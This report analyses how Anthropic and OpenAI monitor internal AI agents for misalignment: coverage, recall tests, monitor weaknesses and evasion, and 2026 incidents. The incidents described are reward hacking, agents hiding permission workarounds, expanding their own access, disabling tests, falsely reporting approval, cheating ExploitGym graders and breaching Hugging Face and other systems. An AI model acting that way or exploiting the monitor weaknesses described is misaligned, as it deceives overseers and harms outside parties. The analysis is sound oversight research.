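Fixing a problem that arises in training can mean discarding some of that training. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning after seeing signs of reward hacking, and resumed from an earlier version that had not learned the behaviour.

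Penalising flagged runs in training could teach a model to evade offline monitors, as it could teach a model to evade a blocking classifier. In October 2025, Anthropic said it did not directly train models against its automated monitoring systems.

Anthropic acknowledged in February and again in April that it had not tested how well its investigations work. It expects investigators to catch blatant misalignment and doesn't think the model could explain it away. It says investigations may not be reliable in subtler cases that lack clear evidence, although they might still lead to changes in training that make future models safer.

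The subtle cases are also the ones where Anthropic relies most on investigators. For example, a monitor might flag an agent that chose a weak baseline for a safety experiment, which made a method look better than it was. The transcript may not show whether the choice was a mistake or deliberate. An investigator would have to compare many runs, perhaps checking whether the agent chooses weak baselines more often in safety research than in other work. A developer could test its investigators by planting such a pattern without telling them, much as it plants artificial attacks to test its monitors.

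A capable model might also try to interfere with the investigation. Anthropic considers this unlikely to succeed in an obvious way, because people do most of the work and discuss at least some of it face to face. If an agent tampered with their messages, they would probably notice and could switch to another messaging service.

A review days later can rarely stop the agent that caused the problem, because the agent's session will normally have ended long before.

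### OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI's system, which it described in March 2026, alerts people much faster, sending them more serious cases within 30 minutes. The company uses its most capable models (GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time) to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. The monitor reads everything the agent saw and did, including its tool calls and chain of thought.

At this level of coverage, even a single harmful action in the covered traffic is almost certain to reach a monitor, including when it is the last thing the agent does. Half an hour is short enough that a person may be able to stop a long-running agent, or at least prevent others from building on its work. But an agent can delete a database or send a file out of the company in much less time.

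A drawback of using the most capable model as the monitor is that it may share the agent's faults. If a model had learned to scheme against its developer, a second copy monitoring it might choose not to report it. An older model is less likely to cooperate with the agent, but it may not understand what a more capable agent is doing.

According to the researcher who presented OpenAI's system, several monitors read every transcript, some running on OpenAI's strongest models and some on older ones. The researcher accepts that collusion between monitors and agents is a concern and that OpenAI needs to measure it, but thinks the strongest models should do most of the monitoring for now. One reason is that the misalignment OpenAI mainly sees is a fixation on completing the task, or on seeming to. An agent with this fault has no long-term plan that another copy of the same model could protect. The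 argument would fail for a model that did have such a plan, which is partly why OpenAI also uses older models as monitors.

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 it usually ran the monitor on the same model as the agent, after checking that this model caught artificial attacks about as well as a weaker one did. By April 2026, it was using Opus 4.6 to monitor the more capable Mythos Preview. Anthropic also ran a few small tests in which a model acting as monitor had a reason to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, but another Claude model did most of the grading, and Anthropic thought the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

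OpenAI later set out a plan to monitor every workload in which its models use tools. This would be a large extension, because coverage figures for coding traffic may not include agents in evaluations or training. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from models in internal testing, so monitoring most ordinary coding work would not have been enough to catch it.

### What the companies have disclosed

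The headline figures make OpenAI's coverage look about twice as high as Anthropic's, but they measure different things:

| | Anthropic, August 2026 | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with full context | About half of the tokens in agent scaffolds | 99.9% of internal coding traffic |
| Coverage without context | All completions with reasoning in common scaffolds, for most users | Not needed |
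| Monitor models | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 Thinking and others, including older models |
| Time until a person reviews a case | Almost always within a week | Within 30 minutes for more serious cases |

In the common scaffolds, Anthropic's monitors read nearly everything at least once, if the completion-only monitor is counted. The main difference is that OpenAI's monitor receives the full context each time. A monitor needs that context to recognise when an agent does something that looks harmless but that the user had forbidden.

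Publishing such figures carries some risk, because future models may learn from them how closely developers watch their work. OpenAI's researcher responded that other developers seemed to be doing worse on monitoring, and that it was more important to make the practice an industry norm. The risk is also lower when coverage is high. A model gains little from learning that monitors read 99.9% of its work, whereas a 0.2% rate shows it where it is least likely to be seen. Anthropic publishes its sampling rates anyway and withholds only the specific weaknesses.

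As of mid-2026, GovAI knew of no publication by Google or Meta about offline monitoring of their internal agents. Google's published study of probes in Gemini concerns requests for help with cyberattacks, which is a different problem. Either company may run offline monitors on its internal agents without describing them, so outsiders can't compare the two with Anthropic and OpenAI on coverage, staffing or speed.

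The published figures also come almost entirely from the companies that run the monitors. METR reviewed Anthropic's October 2025 report and could read the redacted passages. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so. The METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's pipeline gained direct experience of the system, but was looking for weaknesses and did not check the coverage figures.

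## How well the transcript monitors detect harmful actions

Developers still have almost no real cases of sabotage to measure recall on. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that neither its monitors nor its employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to one of its sabotage scenarios. Recall measured on artificial attacks depends heavily on who made the attacks and how.

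### Where the test attacks come from

Synthetic transcripts are the easiest test cases to produce. A language model writes the agent's part, including the attack, and often invents the results of the agent's commands, so that nothing runs on a real computer. A developer can generate hundreds of transcripts and choose which kinds of sabotage they contain, which makes them useful for comparing two versions of a monitor. They are less reliable for predicting what the monitor will catch in real use. The attacks are only as skilful as the model that wrote them, and a monitor may flag a transcript because the invented results look staged.

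In benchmarks such as SHADE-Arena, the agent's commands actually run in a test environment, so testers can separate attacks that succeed from those that fail. But the agent attacks because the testers gave it a harmful side task, and a model that attacked without being told to might choose a different moment or method.

Developers can also test a monitor on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic tested its completion-only monitor, which reads an agent's reasoning and commands without the earlier conversation, on three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had trained to undermine the company. The monitor flagged all three. However, Anthropic had not explicitly trained these models to conceal their actions, so the result is weak evidence of whether the monitor would catch a model that hides its intentions.

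Anthropic's auditors failed to detect that another model organism was misaligned, because it misbehaved only under conditions that the audit did not reproduce. The monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour. A monitor only has to recognise bad behaviour when it happens, while an audit has to provoke it first.

Editing real transcripts gives more natural test cases because everything before the edit is genuine, including the user's vague request and the clutter of a real codebase. The editing takes skilled work, and Anthropic's February test had only five such transcripts. Staff picked sessions that offered good opportunities for harm and wrote the attacks in by hand, but they did not keep revising the attacks until one got past a monitor. The test therefore measures recall against a plausible first attempt by an attacker who has had no practice.

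Staff can test a monitor's worst case by trying to evade it. A METR staff member who did this with Anthropic's monitor found ways to evade it, and the best of them worked almost every time. Because this result depends on what the attacker knows, it can't be averaged with the others, and no single recall figure applies to every agent.

### The February 2026 results

Anthropic called its February tests an early pilot. The monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The last column of the table shows the 95% confidence interval that follows from the size of each sample:

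| Test set | Transcripts | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of subtle attacks | 187 | 91% | 86% to 95% |
| Simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% | 91% to 100% |
| Attacks from researchers working with Apollo Research | 46 | 98% | 88% to 99.9% |
| Real transcripts edited by hand | 5 | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |

The most realistic test set is also the smallest, with five attacks. A monitor that missed half of such attacks would still catch all five about 3% of the time.

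The attackers were also weak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, wrote the UK institute's attacks, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulated the command results in the largest set. The monitor, Opus 4.5, was much more capable than either, but the agents it monitored at Anthropic included the newer Opus 4.6.

These results look much better than the 50% and 70% in Anthropic's 2025 tests, probably partly because the model was better and partly because the threshold for flagging was much lower. The February test covered only the first stage, not the classifier that then removed common false alarms, so 91% is the share of attacks that entered the queue. The share that reached a person was unknown.

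### The April 2026 results

Anthropic generated synthetic reasoning for high-stakes work, such as infrastructure and alignment research, by asking a model without refusal training to play a misaligned character. The completion-only monitor flagged 72% of these single completions. In some of those it missed, the character considered a harmful action and then rejected it. The monitor gave its verdict without reasoning first, and it sometimes missed such passages even when Anthropic thought the signal was clear enough to catch.

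The same monitor caught 96% of SHADE-Arena conversations that Anthropic had selected for stealth, and 97% after Anthropic removed the passages in which the agent openly discussed its harmful goal. These figures are higher than 72% partly because a conversation contains many completions and a flag on any of them counts. If the monitor had an independent 72% chance of flagging each incriminating completion, it would flag at least one of two 92% of the time and at least one of three 98% of the time. The 72% figure is more relevant for an agent that produces only one incriminating completion.

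For the prompt-and-completion monitor, Anthropic tested both the early version, which answered immediately, and the later one, which reasons first:

| Test | Immediate answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena attacks by an agent that reasons in writing | 94% | 97% |
| SHADE-Arena attacks by an agent that does not | 89% | 94% |
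| Successful attacks by Mythos Preview in Minimal-LinuxBench | 70% | 93% |
| Attacks written by staff in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Internal test set after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 81% | 87% |
| Internal test set after 400,000 tokens of harmless text | 77% | 87% |
| MonitorBench Hard | 90% | 87% |
| MonitorBench Hard after 200,000 harmless tokens | 68% | 63% |
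| MonitorBench Hard with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |
| Ordinary internal traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

The Minimal-LinuxBench result is probably the best evidence of how well the monitors detect a capable attacker. The attacks came from Mythos Preview, a stronger model than the monitor, and the test includes only the 69 runs in which Mythos Preview achieved its harmful objective. The reasoning monitor missed about five of them, while the earlier version missed about 21.

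Apart from the tests with long harmless text, the monitor had its lowest recall on the only real misbehaviour in the table. It caught five of seven cases, which is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 29% to 96%. These were reckless actions rather than sabotage, and staff had often learned of them by some other route. Even so, the monitor caught every synthetic case of scheming, so it may be better at detecting scheming than at detecting an agent that cuts corners to finish a job.

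The SHADE-Arena rows also show that the monitor does not depend entirely on the agent's written reasoning. Recall was 94% when the agent did not reason in writing, only three points lower than when it did.

Anthropic also read some of the monitors' reasoning and concluded that they were reasonably open about what they detected, which is some evidence against monitors detecting attacks without reporting them. None of these tests covers sandbagging, where a model deliberately does mediocre work. Anthropic's best guess is that recall is high for most of the harm a coding agent could do, but it explicitly excludes sandbagging from that estimate.

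### What the flag rates add

The share of traffic flagged, shown in the last row of the table, is close to the false positive rate, and it more than tripled when the monitor began to reason. Some of the improvement in recall may therefore come from flagging more traffic rather than from distinguishing harmful actions more accurately. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would need to compare both versions at the same flag rate, for instance by raising the new version's threshold until it flagged 0.3% of traffic. It has published only one flag rate for each version.

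The completion-only monitor flagged 1.2% of traffic. The monitors behind all the April recall figures therefore flag roughly one case in a hundred, far more than anyone could read. The second-stage filter cuts the prompt-and-completion monitor's flags to about one case in 2,000, and the summarising tool then selects the few that reach a researcher.

The first monitor flags any transcript that is suspicious enough, but the summarising tool in effect selects only the few dozen worst of the week. If traffic doubles and staff still read about 50 transcripts, the same attack will be read only if its transcript ranks among the worst of about twice as many flagged transcripts, even if every monitor performs as well as before.

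### Why long transcripts are harder

Agents now work for hours and produce transcripts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, in which one harmful action takes up a few lines. Anthropic simulated this by adding harmless text to its test transcripts. On its internal test set, which combines the synthetic transcripts, the staff exercise and the seven real cases, the reasoning monitor still caught 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 tokens (roughly 300,000 words) of harmless text added.

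The monitor did worse on MonitorBench Hard, a set of attacks designed to be difficult for monitors. Recall fell from 87% to 63% when 200,000 harmless tokens came before the attack, and to 32% when another 200,000 came after it. The test has only 20 transcripts, each judged three times, so the difference between the two versions of the monitor without this padding (90% and 87%) is two verdicts out of 60. The fall to 32% is far too large to be explained by a couple of verdicts.

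Anthropic considers the hardest version of the test less realistic because the monitor reads the transcript only once, at the end, with the attack in the middle. In real use, the monitor runs many times in a single transcript. At the 25% sampling rate in common scaffolds, an average of only about three more consequential actions follow a harmful one before the monitor reads it. There will usually be little harmless text after the attack, so 63% is a better guide to real use than 32%. Later samples also give the monitor more chances to catch the attack, though a monitor that missed it once is likely to miss it again.

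This defence is weaker when the monitor samples rarely. At a rate of 0.2%, about 500 more actions follow on average before the monitor takes its next sample, if the run lasts that long. A lot of other text may have accumulated by then, so the hardest test may be fairly realistic.

### An end-to-end estimate

An attack reaches the attention of someone who recognises it only if every part of the system works. Let c be the chance that a monitor reads the harmful action, r1 the recall of the first stage, r2 the share of correct flags that survive the second stage, and r3 the share of surviving cases that a human reader recognises. The overall chance of detection is

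q = c × r1 × r2 × r3

A reasonable middle value for r1 from the April tests is 87%. The only published evidence on r2 is Anthropic's test with five planted attacks from its staff exercise, in which the second stage passed four of them on. Nobody has published a value for r3, so the estimate uses an invented 90%.

With those values, r1 × r2 × r3 is 0.87 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 63%. Coverage depends on where the agent works. In agent scaffolds, the coverage of about half of all tokens reported in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives a c of about 0.5 for a harmful passage at a random place:

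| Situation | c | Estimated detection | Range from r2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor with full context reads everything | 100% | 63% | 22% to 78% |
| Agent scaffold, completion-only monitor also forwards 72% of harmful steps | 86% | 54% | 19% to 67% |
| Agent scaffold, prompt-and-completion monitor alone | 50% | 31% | 11% to 39% |
| Start of a 100-action run sampled at 0.2% | 18% | 11% | 4% to 14% |
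| Session outside the monitoring system | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row assumes that the agent's reasoning reveals the harm and that the two monitors miss different cases. The figure in the fourth row is probably too high, because it uses 87% for the first stage even though transcripts from rarely sampled traffic are longer and harder to monitor. Anthropic widened its offline monitoring at the end of August, so some traffic may now belong in a row further up the table.

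The ranges are wide because four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99.5%. It is hard to tell which end is more likely. The five attacks took place on a single day and may have competed for places, since 30 summaries a week is only about four a day. That would make the second stage look worse than it is. Anthropic also does not say which version of the first monitor was running. The early version flagged only four of the same five transcripts, so the missed one may never have reached the second stage. However, the second stage did not pass on either of the two real mass deletions of cluster jobs that the monitor had flagged, which suggests a lower rate.

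A larger test would take little effort and would narrow the range for r2 considerably. If Anthropic planted 50 transcripts over several weeks and 40 got through, the range would be 66% to 90%. The same test could measure r3 if the reviewers weren't told that the transcripts were planted. Anthropic said in April that it had not tested the whole pipeline on transcripts from someone trying to evade it.

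If the pipeline catches 31% of attacks, as estimated, and catches or misses each one independently, it would miss eight in a row about 5% of the time. Finding no attacks is therefore good evidence that there weren't dozens in the monitored scaffolds, but weak evidence that there weren't three or four.

### Would a misaligned model attack more than once?

Anthropic responds to the problem of missed attacks by arguing that a model that attacks at all would probably attack several times, so the monitors would catch at least one attempt. It supports this with the calculation described earlier, in which a model with n good opportunities attacks at the rate that makes exactly one attack most likely.

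The footnote that contains the calculation has a misprint. For the chance that the model attacks either never or at least twice, it gives (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1), which is the chance of exactly one attack. The correct value is

1 − (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1)

The values that Anthropic quotes fit the corrected formula, which gives 56% for three opportunities and tends to 63% as n grows.

That 63% includes cases with no attack, so it doesn't show that an attacker would attack again. As the number of opportunities grows, the chance of at least one attack also approaches 63%, and the chance of two or more approaches 26%. A second attack therefore follows a first in about 42% of cases when there are many opportunities, and in 37% when there are only three.

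A lower attack rate makes a second attack less likely still. The next table gives the results for many opportunities, and uses the 31% estimate for the chance of catching each attack:

| Average number of attacks | Chance of a second, given a first | Chance of catching at least one, given an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 32% |
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 84% | 64% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 95% |

Anthropic also expects repeated attacks for other reasons, mainly that a model would have difficulty keeping its attack rate so low. Copies of the same model run in huge numbers of separate sessions, and each would have to pass up nearly every opportunity without information about what the others had done. Anthropic's tests suggest that Mythos Preview could not control its behaviour that precisely. thezvi objects that the evidence on such covert abilities comes from evaluations, and a model with those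 abilities might recognise that it was being evaluated and behave differently.

The difficulty of tuning helps Anthropic's argument if nothing else is known about the attack rate. Suppose the average number of attacks could be anything from one in a thousand to one thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely. Given one attack, a second would follow about 87% of the time, because only a narrow range of rates is likely to produce exactly one. But months of monitoring without a serious finding make high rates unlikely for a model already in use. If the average is at most one, with the same assumption otherwise, a second attack follows only about 21% of the time. The argument is therefore most useful for a newly deployed model, whose attack rate could still be high, and much less useful against the rare attacks that months without a serious finding don't rule out.

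Repetition also makes detection more likely only if each attempt gives the monitors a new chance to catch it. An average detection rate of 31% could mean that every attack has a 31% chance of being caught, or that the pipeline always catches 31% of the kinds of attack and never catches the rest. In the second case, a model could repeat an attack that the pipeline misses and never be caught. Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview would reliably exploit the known weaknesses, but that judgement is about what the model knows, and the probability calculation gives it no further support.

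Anthropic's conclusion excludes attacks that change a model's weights or prompts to discourage further attacks, since one success could leave no later attacks to detect. It also covers only harm that Anthropic can undo. At a detection rate of 31%, an average of about two attacks would succeed before the pipeline caught one. Staff could then look for earlier backdoors in research code, but they could not undo an earlier theft of model weights.

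### OpenAI's comparison with employee reports

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said in March 2026 that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported through internal channels, as well as incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding transcripts over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from red-teaming, and no real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity.

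A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, close to the number of transcripts that Anthropic's researchers read. The alert rate, at most about one in 10,000, is not comparable to Anthropic's 1%, because it covers moderate alerts that go to people, while Anthropic's figure covers everything the first monitor flags.

The comparison with employee reports is useful because it tests the monitor on real cases, but the strength of the evidence depends partly on the number of reports. If employees reported 20 incidents and the monitor caught them all, its recall on incidents of that kind is probably at least 86%. If it caught all of 100 reported incidents, its recall is probably at least 97%.

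A larger problem is that employees mostly report what is easy to see. In a hypothetical set of 100 incidents, 40 are obvious and 60 are subtle. The monitor catches all of the obvious ones and 18 of the subtle ones, so its recall is 58%. If employees notice only ten incidents, all obvious, the monitor will have flagged everything they reported despite missing 42 of the 100. GovAI likewise objects that outsiders learn little from the result if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

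A commenter asked the researcher who presented OpenAI's monitor how the company tests it against attacks meant to evade it. The researcher replied that the model itself would have to think of such an attack. OpenAI's models currently seem easy to monitor and appear unable to control what they write in their chain of thought, so their planning should be visible to the monitor. This is a fair reason to expect the monitor to catch most deliberate schemes for now, as long as the reasoning stays readable. It doesn't apply to misbehaviour that needs no plan, such as a careless deletion that the monitor misclassifies as part of the task. The researcher agreed that red-teaming the monitor, and training models to obscure their reasoning to test it, were high priorities.

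OpenAI did not monitor 0.1% of its coding traffic. This traffic comes mainly from custom or local setups, which OpenAI said it was working to cover. It is not a random sample, since an engineer with an unusual setup may also be doing unusual work.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI concludes that neither company has published enough for outsiders to judge how effective its offline monitoring is overall. Anthropic's test with five planted transcripts partly addresses GovAI's complaint that figures for the later stages are missing, but five transcripts are too few to resolve it.

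The first four of GovAI's five recommendations would supply most of what the end-to-end estimate lacks. GovAI asks companies to report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, which is c. It also asks what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human review, which is r1 × r2. Measuring this product directly is better than multiplying two separate measurements, because the attacks that the first stage passes on may be easier or harder than average for the second stage to catch. Finally, GovAI asks how often reviewers escalate the attacks sent to them, which is r3.

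The fourth recommendation is to report the time between an attack and its detection. Both companies' published review times cover only cases that the system found. If a monitor misses an attack and a later sample or a colleague reveals it a month afterwards, the delay is a month, and only a test with planted attacks would include that delay.

GovAI's last recommendation is to make synthetic attacks resemble those a real misaligned model might make, since the other figures mean little without this. It is the hardest to follow because nobody has a real example of serious sabotage to copy. A developer can at least check for obvious artificiality by removing the harmful steps from planted transcripts, mixing them with ordinary ones, and asking a model to pick out the planted ones. If the model succeeds, the monitor may be using the same clues, which would make its measured recall too high by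 an unknown amount. If it fails, the test shows only that the setting looks natural. Staff exercises and model organisms can only partly show whether a model with its own reasons for sabotage would choose the same attacks.

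## What monitoring found and missed in 2026

In 2026, the monitors on internal traffic mostly found agents that broke rules to finish a task. The year's most serious incidents happened largely in tests, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had its main monitors running.

### Routine findings

In March, OpenAI reported that its internal coding agents could be too eager to work around restrictions to achieve a user's goal, especially when the user's request inadvertently encouraged it. Its monitor caught agents trying to disguise commands, bypass restrictions, upload files to the public internet and plant instructions for the user to follow. OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging.

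The reason for such behaviour is often unclear. In one case, a model received hundreds of requests in a row for the time and began to answer with instructions to run destructive commands. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while some readers of its report thought the model was trying to make the prompts stop. A monitor can flag the answer either way, but a confused model needs better training on repetitive input, while one trying to stop the prompts might only need a way to end the conversation.

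OpenAI's figures amount to at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 conversations. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers 8,600 real coding sessions outside the developers' internal use, reports much higher rates. Severe monitor evasion and severe misrepresentation of success each occurred in about 2% of sessions. Agents merged code without authorisation, falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work, and quietly disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't do so.

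OpenAI's agents may behave better than those in the study, but a gap of about 200 times or more probably also reflects different ideas of what counts as severe. For example, disabling a test and claiming success may not have met OpenAI's threshold for a moderate alert.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company reviewed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing widespread internal use on 24 February. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. This was the first time Anthropic had held such a review before internal use.

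A review this short can rule out common misbehaviour but not rare kinds. If an agent does something harmful in one session out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of including an example. At that rate, internal use would produce about ten examples in every 100,000 sessions.

Anthropic's card goes on to describe problems of this rare kind. It highlights reckless actions carried out with great skill, and includes case studies in which the model covered up that it had worked round a permission or seen the correct answer to its task. During training, monitors had recorded related behaviour, such as the model extending its own access when something blocked it. They found no clear deception that wasn't roughly aimed at solving the task, and no sign of unexpected long-term goals.

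Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the model's development. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

### Three mass deletions at Anthropic

Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by mistake, and these are the clearest cases of a monitor failing while it was running. The monitor's first stage flagged both incidents, but the second stage, which looks for sabotage, escalated neither.

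An agent with no logs or monitor made the third deletion, and staff learned of it only when the jobs disappeared. Extending the usual monitoring to that agent might not have alerted them. The first stage would probably have flagged the deletion, but the second stage might well have discarded the flag, as it did for the other two. To catch accidents as well as sabotage, Anthropic would need to change the second stage's criteria or send some flags elsewhere. For example, the owners of the deleted jobs could confirm within minutes that something had gone wrong, so researchers would not have to use any of their 50 or so weekly transcript reviews on it.

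A transcript would still have helped afterwards, because investigators could have looked for signs that the agent knew whose jobs it was deleting.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The agents that attacked it in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and were looking for answers to the test tasks. They had turned an internal software service into a message board, and they used flaws in the same service to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

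OpenAI had no misalignment monitor reading the agents' reasoning and actions at the time, though it could examine them later. Its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding. It had also switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, because they would have interfered with a test of the models' full abilities. A monitor that only reads transcripts would not have interfered, because it doesn't change the test score.

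Staff and ordinary security tools nevertheless noticed parts of the activity several times:

| Date in 2026 | What staff or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not stop the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
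| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the software service | Staff found that someone had gained administrator control, took the service offline and closed the known routes |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual use of internal identities | Staff stopped the test and connected it with Hugging Face the next day |

Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. They first extracted data from a Hugging Face server on 11 July, two weeks after the scanning alert and six days after staff discovered the administrator-level break-in. OpenAI recognised on 20 July that its own agents were probably involved.

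Agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan machines and look for weaknesses, so a security alert about them can look like evidence that the test is working. This helps explain the decision on 27 June. It is more useful to check whether the agent has gone beyond its assigned target. A monitor that has the task instructions can do this, but a general security tool may not have information about the target.

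Responders had linked the June alert to the message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face while investigating an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, activity that OpenAI says did not contribute to the attack. During the investigation, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. If the agents had not also targeted OpenAI's systems, Hugging Face might have had to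 make the connection itself, from an OpenAI server address found in its own investigation.

The security tools that raised these alarms were also at some risk. Axios reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Monitors that read transcripts face the same risk if the agent can reach the computers they run on.

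### Would a monitor have stopped the attack?

OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitor it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents openly discussed their attempts to deceive the test's automated graders in their reasoning. They sometimes tried to alter their own records, but OpenAI found no case in which this changed what graders or monitors saw. However, OpenAI had revised its monitoring after the attack and was judging it on a case whose outcome it knew, so the claim probably makes detection look easier than it would have been in July.

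An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and people had already decided once to let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, which it was not in June. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

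Shutting down AI work can take time, even when the decision is quick. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym across the company on 20 July, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 29 July it found another version still running. It is now building tools to halt all evaluations of a given type, or all runs by a given kind of agent, at once.

The speed of review mattered because the agents worked quickly together, and a review that reached a person within a week would have been of little use. In a summary of his investigation with two METR researchers, Greenblatt (2026), of the research organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours they worked out a way to cheat that applied across ExploitGym, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

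OpenAI's later analysis also suggests that developers who can't monitor every test run could start with long runs on tasks that no model has solved. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

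When OpenAI searched old training transcripts, it found that the research model had increasingly probed its surroundings as training went on, particularly when its normal tools were missing or broken. Training reinforced some of this behavior. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program was rewarded after it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Monitoring the training runs might have revealed the habit before the model reached ExploitGym, in time for OpenAI to fix the tasks that reinforced it.

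Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises preparing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of only the events between 7 and 13 July. That period begins after the warnings in May, June and early July, so the account of how staff handled those warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

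### Pausing a model, then monitoring it

OpenAI also paused internal use of a long-horizon model, one meant to work on a single task for a long time, and later restored it with added monitoring. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, apparently referring to this model, thought it was a good sign for safety that the company took down a popular system for further testing even though this slowed its own work. The pause is at least evidence that OpenAI will slow its internal research when a model misbehaves.

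thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, quotes that remark but rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to models that keep trying to get round restrictions. Using each failure to find the underlying problem can work, he argues, but fixing one symptom after another stores up a worse failure for later. The training runs behind the Hugging Face attack support his distinction. A monitor could have stopped an agent from breaking out of a particular test, but the model would have kept the habit until OpenAI changed what its training rewarded.

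OpenAI's August plan extends chain-of-thought monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of frontier models. It also adds training against unauthorised access and sets thresholds for intervening in a training run.

More incidents came to light after the attack. In August, OpenAI learned of access to a Medicare portal, and it reported this to the Australian government in September. It also had an incident in a training run in September, after it had announced the wider monitoring.

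### Intrusions that Anthropic found months later

The four intrusions that Anthropic found in its stored evaluation transcripts involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A monitor reading the transcripts during the runs would have had hours to intervene, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of such runs afterwards. According to the prompt in each case, Claude had no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfiguration had left the connection open.

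Anthropic later tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New classifier that blocks actions during evaluations | Reliably catches the behaviour |
| Misuse classifiers for cyberattacks, as used with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto mode's classifier | Would have blocked two of three |
| New offline monitors that read the chain of thought | Missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, caught the others |

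The first result is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic built that classifier in response to these incidents. The last result is the most troubling. In that incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as harmless.

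The same reasoning had initially misled people at Anthropic. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. When investigators edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make a simulation seem less likely, the model acknowledged more possible harm but generally carried on. It stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous.

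One of Anthropic's experiments suggests a possible remedy. Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise a real system. A monitor might therefore be harder to mislead if it judged the evidence before reading the agent's interpretation. Auto mode leaves out the agent's explanations for a similar reason. But removing them everywhere would sacrifice useful evidence, because agents tend to reveal deliberate schemes in their chain of thought. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it.

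This problem will probably recur with newer models. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models took the harmful action only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the test doesn't show what they would do on the real internet. Because such statements are often true, a monitor can't dismiss them and has to check in each case whether the systems are real.

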